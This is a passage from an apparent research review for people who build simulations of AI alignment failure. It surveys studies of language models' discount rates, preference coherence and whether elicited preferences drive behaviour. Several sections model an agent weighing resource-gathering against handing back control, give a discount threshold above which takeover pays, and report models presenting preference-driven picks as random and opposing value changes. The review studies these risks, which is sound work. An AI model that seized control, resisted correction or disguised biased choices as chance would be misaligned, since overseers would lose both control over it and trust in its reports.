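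Other lists cannot measure high levels of patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13. Each model had to state the question at which it would first choose to wait. The resulting discount factors for the three extra weeks lie between 0.62 and 0.95. Compounded over a year, even 0.95 leaves only 41% of a reward's value. But a model that discounts by only 5% a year would switch at the same question and also be assigned 0.95. The sums are also tiny, and people tend to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, a habit that models may have picked up from human writing.

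The search for switching points narrows the range after each answer, so one stray early answer can lead to a badly wrong k. The answers can also be nearly arbitrary. When playing a patient with a heroin addiction, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but took the later payment when it was $925. Its written reasoning favoured the $47 both times.

Option order can also have a large effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94% of the time when it came second and 17% of the time when it came first. Its 55% average mostly reflects position rather than near-indifference between the options. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum at least 92% of the time in either order.

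Small changes of wording mattered less in Fish and colleagues' test of six models, where adding any of 36 names for the user had no significant effect. But a user's name has little bearing on the answer. Mazyaki and colleagues directly told models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction.

### From a measured rate to a long horizon

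Suppose a modeller nevertheless adopts k = 0.0016 per day. The table compares how much of a reward's value remains at longer delays under this k, under an exponential curve matched to it at one year, and under the 5% annual rate that roughly describes GPT-5.

| Delay | Hyperbolic, k = 0.0016 | Exponential, matched at one year | Exponential, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 96% | 99.6% |
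| 1 year | 63% | 63% | 95% |
| 5 years | 26% | 10% | 78% |
| 10 years | 15% | 1% | 61% |
| 50 years | 3% | Below 0.0001% | 8% |

The longest delay in the questionnaire is 186 days, so even the 63% is an extrapolation. At ten years, the choice of discount curve changes the value by a factor of about 15. The value left at ten years also varies across the questionnaire's band, from 22% at k = 0.0010 to 10% at k = 0.0025.

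The ten-year offers provide a rough check on these numbers. An agent with k = 0.0016 values $20,000 in six months at about $15,500 today and $100,000 in ten years at about $14,600, so it would narrowly prefer the smaller sum, but it would wait for $300,000. An agent that discounts at 5% a year would value the $100,000 at about three times as much as the $20,000. With no deadline in the prompt, GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 in 62.5% of its answers and for $300,000 in all of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 81% and 100%. GPT-5.4's answers look more like those of the hyperbolic agent than those of an agent with a 5% rate and little noise. But a patient agent might also hesitate if each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last, because $100,000 would then be less than five times as good as $20,000.

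The discount rate also needs a matching choice sensitivity. Goli and Singh make the probability of choosing an option proportional to V^(1/μ), where V is the option's discounted value and μ is a noise parameter. This is equivalent to applying softmax to the logarithm of V with sensitivity λ = 1/μ. Their noise estimate would therefore give the wrong behaviour in a simulation that applies softmax to V itself.

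### Calendar time and simulation steps

A simulation counts steps, so the modeller has to decide how long a step lasts. If each step is a ten-second action by a software agent, 1,000 steps take less than three hours, and k = 0.0016 per day reduces the value of a reward at the end by about 0.02%. If each step is a month, 1,000 steps take 83 years, and the same k removes 98% of the value. With ten-second steps, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step removes 63% of a reward's value in under 17 minutes.

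This conversion assumes that a model treats waiting and working alike. In the money questions, the model only has to wait, but an agent with a distant goal has to act at every step, and may care more about the number of actions or the effort they take than about when it reaches the goal. A low discount rate also doesn't show that the agent can carry out a long plan, since its errors may accumulate.

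A simulated agent with an assigned deadline needs a cutoff rule and some chance of ignoring it, as well as a smooth discount curve. In some versions of the ten-year offer, the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, so only the six-month payment would arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose that payment, and it almost always chose the larger sum once the deadline was ten years or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as a simple cutoff rule and not real reasoning about time, but correct reasoning would give the same answers because the larger payment takes ten years to arrive. When the deadline was two years, Qwen3-4B chose the larger payment in 82% of its answers, even though it would arrive too late.

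### What else a measured rate may contain

Money is a poor stand-in for the outcomes in most simulations of alignment failure. A person can invest $100 today and earn interest, so it makes sense to prefer it to $100 next year. Finishing a task today earns no interest, and a model that discounts money at 5% might not discount task success at all. It might also treat control over computing power differently from both money and task success.

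The measured rate may also not reflect the model's own preferences, because in Fish and colleagues' study the model chooses on behalf of a user. A sensible assistant would use an ordinary market interest rate whatever its own preferences were. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitudes to risk and loss differed between giving advice and playing a role, and its patience might differ as well. In the *EconEvals* competency test, models followed an interest rate specified in the prompt in 94% to 100% of choices. A deployer can therefore set the rate by instruction, and the model's default then matters little.

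In other studies, the model may be predicting how a person would answer. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked for reasons, Grok referred to what would seem worthwhile "to most people". The heroin persona gives stronger evidence. It raised Qwen3-8B's k from 0.0016 to 0.0025 on the questionnaire, in line with the greater impatience of real patients. But when the model reasoned first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. Both persona results seem to reflect ideas about patients more than the model's own time preference.

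Perceived risk also affects these choices. Gemini's reasons for taking $100 now included the chance that the later payment would never arrive. If a simulation already has a probability of shutdown at each step, as Saklakov's does, using a discount rate taken from such answers could count part of the risk twice.

### Using a range

A modeller should run the simulation with a range of discount rates. A reasonable set would include no discounting, 5% a year, and hyperbolic curves with k between 0.0010 and 0.0025 per day. Across this set, a reward ten years away would keep between 10% and 100% of its value. For small models like the Qwen models, the modeller could add a steep case with k = 0.08 per day, which would leave 0.3%.

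If the results change within the range, the most useful number to publish is the discount rate at which they change. In Saklakov's exponential model with a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a takeover cost of 10r, the AI gains by taking over if γ is above about 0.975. A 5% annual discount rate gives γ = 0.951 if a step is a year and 0.996 if it is a month, so with the other numbers held fixed per step, the AI gains by taking over only if the step is a month.

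New measurements could narrow the range. The researcher would describe the simulation's own outcomes, put the model in the role of the simulated agent, state delays in simulation steps, and present each pair of options in both orders. The researcher would also repeat each choice between an immediate and a delayed outcome with both outcomes moved further into the future. If the model changed its answer as the hyperbolic curve predicts, that would be direct evidence of preference reversal. Most of the studies above provide only indirect evidence of it, from a fitted curve.

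## Extrapolating coherence to future models

Simulations of alignment failure usually involve AI systems more capable than any yet measured, so the modeller has to decide how choice sensitivity, context effects and circular preferences will change as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that preference coherence rises with capability, a trend that would naturally end in an agent with a fixed objective. Later studies with other tests and newer models found a less regular pattern.

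### The case for a trend

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and plotted several measures of coherence against it.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 0.80 |
| Cycle rate (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Error of the fitted utilities | −0.77 |
| Departure from expected utility, stated odds | −0.91 |
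| Departure from expected utility, unstated odds | −0.77 |
| Departure from valuing situations by where they lead | −0.66 |
| Open-ended answers that maximize utility | 0.87 |

These figures come from the paper's first version. The revised version measures fit by held-out accuracy, which also rises with MMLU scores, and reports −0.68 for unstated odds.

The measure with the weakest correlation comes from 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not, and either choice can lead to the promotion or to burnout. The researchers checked whether a model's utilities for the two starting points matched the value of what was likely to follow. The match was better in larger models and broke down when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

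Wang and colleagues found the same general trend in 20 newer models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, so the trend is not confined to hypothetical questions. Preference cycles became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose. Utility fit, however, has little room left to improve. In the study by Zhou and Ackerman, mean held-out accuracy ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6% across seven models, and a 9-billion-parameter model scored 93.6%.

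### Statements graded in seven steps

A harder test uses outcomes that differ only slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) took statements from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. For a statement about a recession, for example, the versions could range from a very deep recession to a very mild one. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the versions, and 100 of 146 graded statements passed.

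Each model was asked to compare all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each combination of a graded statement and a fixed one, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, a condition called "strict monotonicity". The table shows the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 and the share of curves with a statistically detectable trend.

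| Model | Passing curves, reasoning off | Passing curves, reasoning on | Detectable trend, off | Detectable trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The middle size did best in both settings, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. Reasoning does not always help. It lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

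An obvious objection to the test is that one small dip fails a curve. If an agent's true win rates were 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, and it gave 20 independent answers per step, sampling error alone would produce a dip in about 60% of its curves. A dip from 90% to 85% is also not a preference cycle, because the model favours the graded statement at both steps. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict and report a softer measure, the fit of the closest curve that never falls. This fit averaged 0.93 out of 1, so most curves do rise overall.

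Sampling error is a poor explanation for the low scores without reasoning, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all sampling noise. Unclear grading does not explain them either, because the models agreed with the intended order in 97% of direct comparisons between versions. Many of the dips must therefore be responses to the particular wording of a step. In a simulation, they belong in the context shift b, not in λ.

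The score's second weakness is that a flat curve passes, which makes some models look better than they should. A model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the fixed statement may be perfectly coherent, but its choices don't show how it ranks the versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of them had a detectable trend, the lowest share of any model.

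Reasoning also made trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its benefit may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves cannot explain all of Nano's improvement, because at least 35.0% of its curves both pass and have a detectable trend with reasoning on, compared with at most 25.3% with reasoning off. For the two larger models, the published totals are compatible with no improvement among curves with a trend.

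These results need not contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. Graded statements require finer distinctions than random pairs from a varied list. A narrower range of models also lowers the expected correlation. If the correlation is 0.79 across models from very weak to strong, the expected correlation is about 0.39 in a study that covers only a third of that spread with the same scatter. Three models from one family could then easily come out in the wrong order.

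The choice of statements is a bigger limitation for simulations of alignment failure. Ajayi and colleagues left out the categories on power-seeking and self-preservation, and 29 of the 100 graded statements are about United States politics. Scores without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species, but those categories contain only three and four graded statements, respectively.

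Newer models can also be inconsistent between types of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether each of six models' numerical answers to different questions could reflect a single utility function measured in dollars. It rejected this for every model, and which of two offers a model appeared to prefer sometimes depended on the question used.

### Axiom tests on reasoning models

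If reasoning matters more than size, a modeller could extrapolate from the difference between a model with reasoning and the same model without it. *Sparks of Rationality*, from January 2026, measured this difference on the four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, that together imply expected utility maximization. To test completeness, it presented each question in both orders and counted a changed answer as a violation.

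The third axiom, continuity, implies that an agent switches from a sure amount to a gamble only once as the gamble improves. The model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that the preference between two gambles stay the same when the same third outcome is mixed into both.

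Across several families, models complied with the axioms more often when reasoning was on. But the prompts testing continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so a model can pass by calculating expected values, whatever it would prefer without that instruction. The result supports a high λ for a reasoning agent with an explicit numerical goal, but is weaker evidence about an agent that has to weigh its task against human control.

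Reasoning can also introduce considerations that would be absent from a short answer. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it leaned towards "Indifferent" in its written reasoning, partly because an AI cannot receive money. Reasoning also increased position bias in three of the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested for this, so a scenario with more reasoning should not automatically have smaller context effects.

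### Inconsistent errors

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to fail in erratic ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

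The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the study also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were more incoherent but had similar accuracy. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for all models except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that an attempt is going badly than a cause of inconsistency.

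The effect of scale depended on the experiment. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In small models trained to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so the remaining errors became more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they add that bias could come to dominate if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, a problem they do not think their own tasks had to a meaningful degree. Many simulations of alignment failure are about this case.

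Error-incoherence also differs from preference incoherence because it depends on what the developers wanted. The softmax agent values gathering resources (R) at 2, finishing its task (F) at 1 and handing back control (H) at 0. It has the wrong objective if the developers want F, but not if they want R, perhaps because collecting computing power is now its job. The table uses squared error, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried.

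| λ | Cycle rate | Error-incoherence if developers want F | Error-incoherence if developers want R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 32% | 73% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 13% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 0.7% | 99% |

The agent has the same preferences in both columns, and they become easier to see as λ rises. If it has the right objective, its few remaining errors are almost all random, so it looks like a "hot mess" even as it approaches perfect maximizing. Conversely, a model that always chooses R over F, F over H and H over R has circular preferences but no variance on any single question.

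A modeller therefore cannot convert error-incoherence into λ, but can use it to check the simulated agent on long tasks. If real attempts at the same task diverge as the number of actions grows, repeated runs of the simulated agent should diverge at a similar rate.

### Two curves through the same points

Even a clear trend in present models would be hard to extend to future ones. Mazeika and colleagues report 23 models in the main text of their study. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between MMLU score and the logarithm of the cycle rate would run from −0.56 to −0.91. But models from one developer share training data and methods, and of the 33 models listed in the paper's appendix, 14 belong to the Qwen family and nine to the Llama family. If the sample carried only as much information as eight independent models, the interval would widen to −0.19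 to −0.96.

Repeating the analysis without each model family in turn can check for this. Wang and colleagues did so for another trend, in which more capable models more often chose the shorter version of a tedious task. The correlation was weakest, at 0.49, when they left out the Gemini models.

MMLU accuracy, the capability score, cannot exceed 100%, so two future models could both score close to that limit and still differ greatly in what they can do. Wang and colleagues replaced MMLU with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many of their models already scored near the top of MMLU. But changing the score changes the shape of the curve, so a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another.

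Suppose five invented models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on MMLU and have cycle rates of 20%, 14%, 6%, 3% and 1%. One possible curve has the cycle rate shrink by the same fraction with every extra point:

c = 5.5% × exp(−0.075 × (score − 70))

Another makes it a power of the share of questions that the model gets wrong:

c = 0.0117% × (100 − score)^1.89

On a logarithmic scale, the first curve explains 97% of the variation in the five points and the second 99%. The next table extends both curves. For each cycle rate, it also gives the chance that a softmax agent with that rate and evenly spaced utilities picks H at least once in 100 rounds.

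| MMLU score | Cycle rate, first curve | Cycle rate, second curve | At least one H, first curve | At least one H, second curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.90% | 49% | 38% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 0.24% | 36% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.62% | 0.012% | 28% | 0.6% |

At a score of 99%, the two curves' cycle rates differ by a factor of about 50, and so do the chances that a person regains control. Five data points are too few to tell which curve is right. Both could be wrong, because the cycle rate would level off if sampling noise disappeared but circular preferences remained.

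### Would agents remove their own inconsistencies?

A theoretical argument predicts coherence without relying on any curve. Inconsistent agents can lose money and get nothing in return, so something should push them towards consistency. Grace (2021) distinguishes three ways this could happen: the agent has a reason to reform itself, the people or selection processes that produce it favour greater coherence, or coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. AI Impacts (2021) compares an incoherent agent to a company that has three chief executives in succession, each with different priorities, and wastes effort reversing its own policies. On this view, agents that become more coherent generally also become more goal-directed.

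Incoherent agents have less reason to make themselves more coherent than it appears. *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less* points out that an agent in a money pump considers every swap an improvement. It ends up with less money, but it has no obvious reason to trust its dislike of that result over its approval of each step. An agent could also keep an inconsistency but prevent it from causing losses. One commenter gives the example of people who refuse to trade sacred values for ordinary ones, so that a conflict between the two does them no harm.

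People also disagree about whether intelligence in nature has tended toward coherence. *Is strong coherence anti natural* includes the claim that real intelligent systems do not converge on strong coherence, and the reply that humans seem more coherent than other animals. Hägele and colleagues add that systems which optimize one fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so nobody should expect one by default. That is a fair point about a system picked at random, but developers train systems to succeed at tasks.

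Pressure from developers therefore seems the most dependable of the three, but it applies mainly to behaviour that developers test or that affects their results. Training can instil a chosen objective without removing menu effects, as happened with the fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

The cycle-removal test in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* bears directly on whether models would reform their own preferences. A cycle is a set of preferences that loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The test was run in 2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using 50 random sets of six cards from Dominion, a deck-building game. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles, and it chose to remove one every time it was shown one, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did not always do so. Three of the six question wordings asked about keeping the cycle and three about removing it, so GPT-4 could not have produced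 this result by always saying yes.

Two models, both now old, are too few to establish a trend. A card game also has a clear objective, so a cycle in preferences among cards is a mistake about how to win. A model that corrects such a mistake may not be willing to revise its values.

Even if an agent repairs a cycle, its objective depends on how it does so. An agent that prefers R to F, F to H and H to R can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences. Each reversal puts a different option at the top of the ranking, so the same agent could end up with a fixed objective of gathering resources in every round (R), always finishing its task (F) or always handing back control (H).

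### Coding the future as scenarios

Since the evidence does not support a single forecast, a modeller should run several scenarios and change one source of inconsistency at a time. The earlier example, in which a model chose between F and H under five wordings, shows why. The log-odds in favour of F averaged 1.56, with a standard deviation of 0.98 across wordings. Suppose the agent makes this choice in ten rounds, all in the same context.

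| Scenario | λ | Context shifts | Chance of at least one H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | As measured | As measured | 78% |
| Sharper choices | Doubled | As measured | 44% |
| No sampling noise | Infinite | As measured | 6% |
| Stable across contexts | As measured | None | 85% |
| Fully coherent | Infinite | None | 0% |

Reducing sampling noise and removing the context shifts both make the agent more coherent, but the first makes H rarer and the second makes it more common. H becomes more common without the shifts because some contexts had favoured F so strongly that the agent almost never chose anything else. A single "coherence" setting that changed both at once would hide the difference.

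The fully coherent scenario needs several versions, each with a different top-ranked option, because the 0% in the table assumes that F stays above H. For long tasks, the modeller can add a scenario in which noise grows with the number of actions, as the results of Hägele and colleagues suggest.

The utilities may change as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed and to power gained by force. The utilities of different models also became more alike with scale, which they attribute to overlapping training data. The correlation between MMLU score and the spread of utilities was −0.98, but each point combines a model with its four nearest neighbours, which makes the trend look tighter than it is. A simulation with agents from several developers should therefore include one run where the agents' utilities are independent and one where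 they are shared, since agents that are supposed to check one another may all have the same preferences.

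## Whether elicited preferences predict behaviour

A modeller who gives a simulated agent fitted utilities assumes that those utilities drive a language model's behaviour as well as its choices when asked to pick between two outcomes. Even in the open-ended test described earlier, the models only had to answer a question. Several studies from 2026 looked instead at advice, refusals, persistence, medical decisions and quality of work, and found that preferences predicted some of these far better than others.

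### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether seven models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The outcomes came from four lists. Three were about saving lives and varied the religion, animal species or country of those saved, and the fourth was about political policies. On the country list, GPT-5.4 mini ranked saving 60 people from Indonesia near the top and saving one person from Russia near the bottom. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

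Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. It had two versions, identical except that the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models, which was not told about the sponsor, compared the two entries in both orders and could declare a tie.

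Zhou and Ackerman also compared entries that differed in other ways:

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first version, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

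The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The panel declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 high–low pairs, so even at the top of the interval, a better outcome would bring a net gain of only about three wins per 100 pairs.

### What the controls rule out

The appeal for effort raised quality on the same tasks under the same judging procedure. This counts against explaining the first row by judges who can't detect better writing, or by models that always do their best. The appeal also changed the texts in ways that a program can count. Incident reports grew by about 66 words after the appeal, but by fewer than two when the outcome was high-ranked.

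The models seem to have taken some account of the sponsor, since harmful outcomes, such as research into weapons that target ethnic groups, appeared in the same place in the prompt and made the entries worse, even after the researchers had removed refusals. Small differences in utility don't seem to explain the lack of effect either, since each extra unit of utility between the two outcomes multiplied the odds of a win by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

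*Do LLMs have desires* (Ackerman, 2026) used writing tasks because even a strong appeal for effort did not raise the models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Those tests therefore could not have shown whether an incentive matters.

These results are hard to reconcile with an agent that has a fixed objective and believes the prompt. If such an agent had no reason to conserve effort, it would do its best whenever winning would bring about something it valued, so asking it to try harder could not improve its work. If it did have a reason to conserve effort, it should try harder for outcomes it valued more.

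But the models may not have believed the prompt. When a commenter suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake, Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes had changed their behaviour and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is more convincing, because a model trained to avoid contributing to harm might write a worse essay on seeing the word "bioweapons", whether or not it believed the sponsor was real. The study also left out the strongest models because of their cost.

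The harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman chose them without reference to the models' rankings, but most models would presumably rank them very low. Three of the four lists contain only rescues, so most of the low-ranked outcomes were still good. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to worse work for policies the models disliked, not better work for those they favoured. A model's preferences may therefore affect its work only when it strongly opposes the outcome. A modeller could represent this in a simulation as a drop in quality below some level of utility, with no effect above it.

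### Advice and refusals

Preferences are much more clearly connected to advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model which of two possible donation recipients had the more positive impact on the world, and used the answers to rank 72 recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the first rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

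But the two questions are nearly the same. A model that judges one charity to do more good than another will naturally recommend it, whether or not the model has goals of its own. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that a model's judgements carry over to a new conversation, but weaker evidence that it acts on such goals.

The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a view by refusing. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question up to 100 times until the model answered. All five models refused more often when the recipients ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. But the ranking may not have caused the refusals, since a controversial recipient could both rank low and trigger a refusal that the developer had trained into the model.

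These correlations also use each recipient's total over many questions. For individual questions, the rankings of the two recipients explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts, so a simulated agent that refused strictly according to its utilities would be much too predictable.

The same study found little effect on the quality of work. In one test, the user promised to donate prize money to a named recipient if the model answered a reading question correctly. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. The differences were under one percentage point.

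On longer tasks with software tools, none of the models did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. This test could easily have missed a small effect. Even if the runs were independent, the margin of error on a 50% success rate would be about four percentage points for the general tasks and seven for the hacking puzzles.

### Persistence and supposedly random choices

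*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which effort did vary with the recipient. The researchers told models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, the models rated from 0 to 100 how much they would like $10 to go to each recipient. The correlation between the ratings and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

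Betley and colleagues call this experiment exploratory. With about 15 recipients per model, the 95% interval for Claude runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85, and the intervals for the other two models include zero. They also excluded refusals, which were common for some recipients. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs.

A model that stops early isn't necessarily making less effort. In one run, Claude stopped after three attempts, reported that no money had left the wallet, and asked the user whether to keep trying. A model might check with the user sooner when the recipient is controversial. The number of attempts also depended on who chose the recipient. Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when the prompt let them choose, so a simulated agent that sets its own goals may need extra persistence.

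This result need not contradict the writing study. In the bitcoin task, benefiting the recipient is the task itself, whereas in the writing study the outcome is a side effect of winning. The model in the bitcoin task also chooses after each error whether to try again or stop, which resembles a forced choice more than the many small decisions in an essay do. The two studies used different models, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same ones.

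Preferences can also affect decisions that a user wants to leave to chance. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them to pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated with how often it picked each activity at 0.82 when it had no tools, 0.53 when it could check a clock, and 0.14 when it could flip a coin. With the clock, it often read the time and then made up a rule that selected the activity it preferred.

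Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings also overlapped with the models' views of what would be good for the user, which makes it hard to separate their own preferences from an attempt to help. Most biased answers presented the pick as random, so a modeller can't tell from a model's explanations how strongly preferences affect its choices.

### Objectives inferred from decisions

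Another approach skips stated preferences and infers an objective from decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical cases. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that a patient was ill. In another, it diagnosed illness, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. The researchers then fitted a softmax rule with three costs: c_FP for a false alarm, c_FN for a missed illness and c_defer for deferring. If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected costs are

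diagnose illness: (1 − p) × c_FP
rule it out: p × c_FN
defer: c_defer

As with other softmax fits, the choices identify the costs only relative to one another. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were fairly consistent with their fitted costs. But all of them struggled to describe those costs when asked, and to adopt different costs specified in the prompt. The fitted costs described the models' decisions substantially better than the models' own statements did.

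Deferring is the closest action in these studies to handing back control (H), so an error in its penalty could matter a great deal in a simulation of alignment failure. Suppose a model's decisions imply penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. Apart from noise, it defers when the probability of illness is between 12.5% and 50%. If its stated penalty for deferring is 0.2, a simulated agent using that value would defer between 5% and 80%. The simulation would then greatly overstate the model's willingness to involve a person.

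These fits treat the model's stated probabilities as its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues had examined that assumption in February 2026, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a stated probability contains everything the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill, then among patients given a 30% chance of illness, illness should be equally common in those the model diagnoses as ill and those it does not. If illness is more common among the diagnosed, the model's decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

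A model that made every decision at random would pass this test, so the researchers also checked whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires knowing the model's utilities. They found that decisions contained information beyond the stated probabilities, though only a little for the strongest models. For weaker models, a fit based on stated probabilities would treat this information as noise and tend to underestimate the choice sensitivity λ.

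Abels and colleagues made a similar comparison using games. They fitted preferences to models' answers to separate questions, then used those preferences to predict what would happen in the last round of each game, where planning and discounting no longer matter. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the player's own payoff, while errors about the partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the model. Utilities may therefore transfer well for one part of an outcome and badly for another.

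### Separate weights for each kind of action

Taken together, these studies suggest that preferences can steer what a model recommends or refuses without steering how well it works. A single utility function that drives everything would miss this. The modeller can instead give each kind of action t its own weight w_t, so that the log-odds of choosing action a over action b are

λ[w_t(U(a) − U(b)) + s(a) − s(b)]

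U is the elicited utility of the outcome, and s is how strongly instructions and training favour the action for other reasons. Utilities have no effect on the action when w_t = 0, and affect it as much as they affect forced choices when w_t = 1.

| Kind of action | Evidence | Range of w to test |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an option | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for donation advice | 0 to 1 |
| Refusing a request | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, but reversed for one model on another task | −0.5 to 1 |
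| Trying again after a failure | Correlations of 0.42 to 0.62, from an exploratory test | 0 to 1 |
| Quality of written work | Odds of a win multiplied by 0.93 to 1.14 per unit of utility | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The last range assumes that the noise σ in the utility fits was about 1, so that one unit of utility changes the log-odds of a forced choice by about 1.2. In the writing study, one unit changed the log-odds of a win by between −0.07 and 0.13, at most about a tenth as much. The other ranges are guesses, because a correlation doesn't show how much one quantity changes with another. The range for refusals includes negative values because one model that Slama and colleagues tested refused reading questions more often when a correct answer would benefit a recipient it preferred.

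Better data would narrow the ranges. For persistence, the modeller needs the number of attempts for each outcome. Suppose a model averages five attempts for one recipient and ten for another, and its chance of giving up after a failure stays constant for each recipient. It then gives up after 20% of failures for the first and 10% for the second, so its log-odds of trying again are 1.39 and 2.20. If the recipients' utilities differ by 2, the effect is about 0.41 per unit of utility, which gives a weight of about 0.34 if σ is 1.

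Even a weight this small can affect the outcome of a simulation. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the agent would eventually succeed 21% of the time for the first recipient and 34% of the time for the second.

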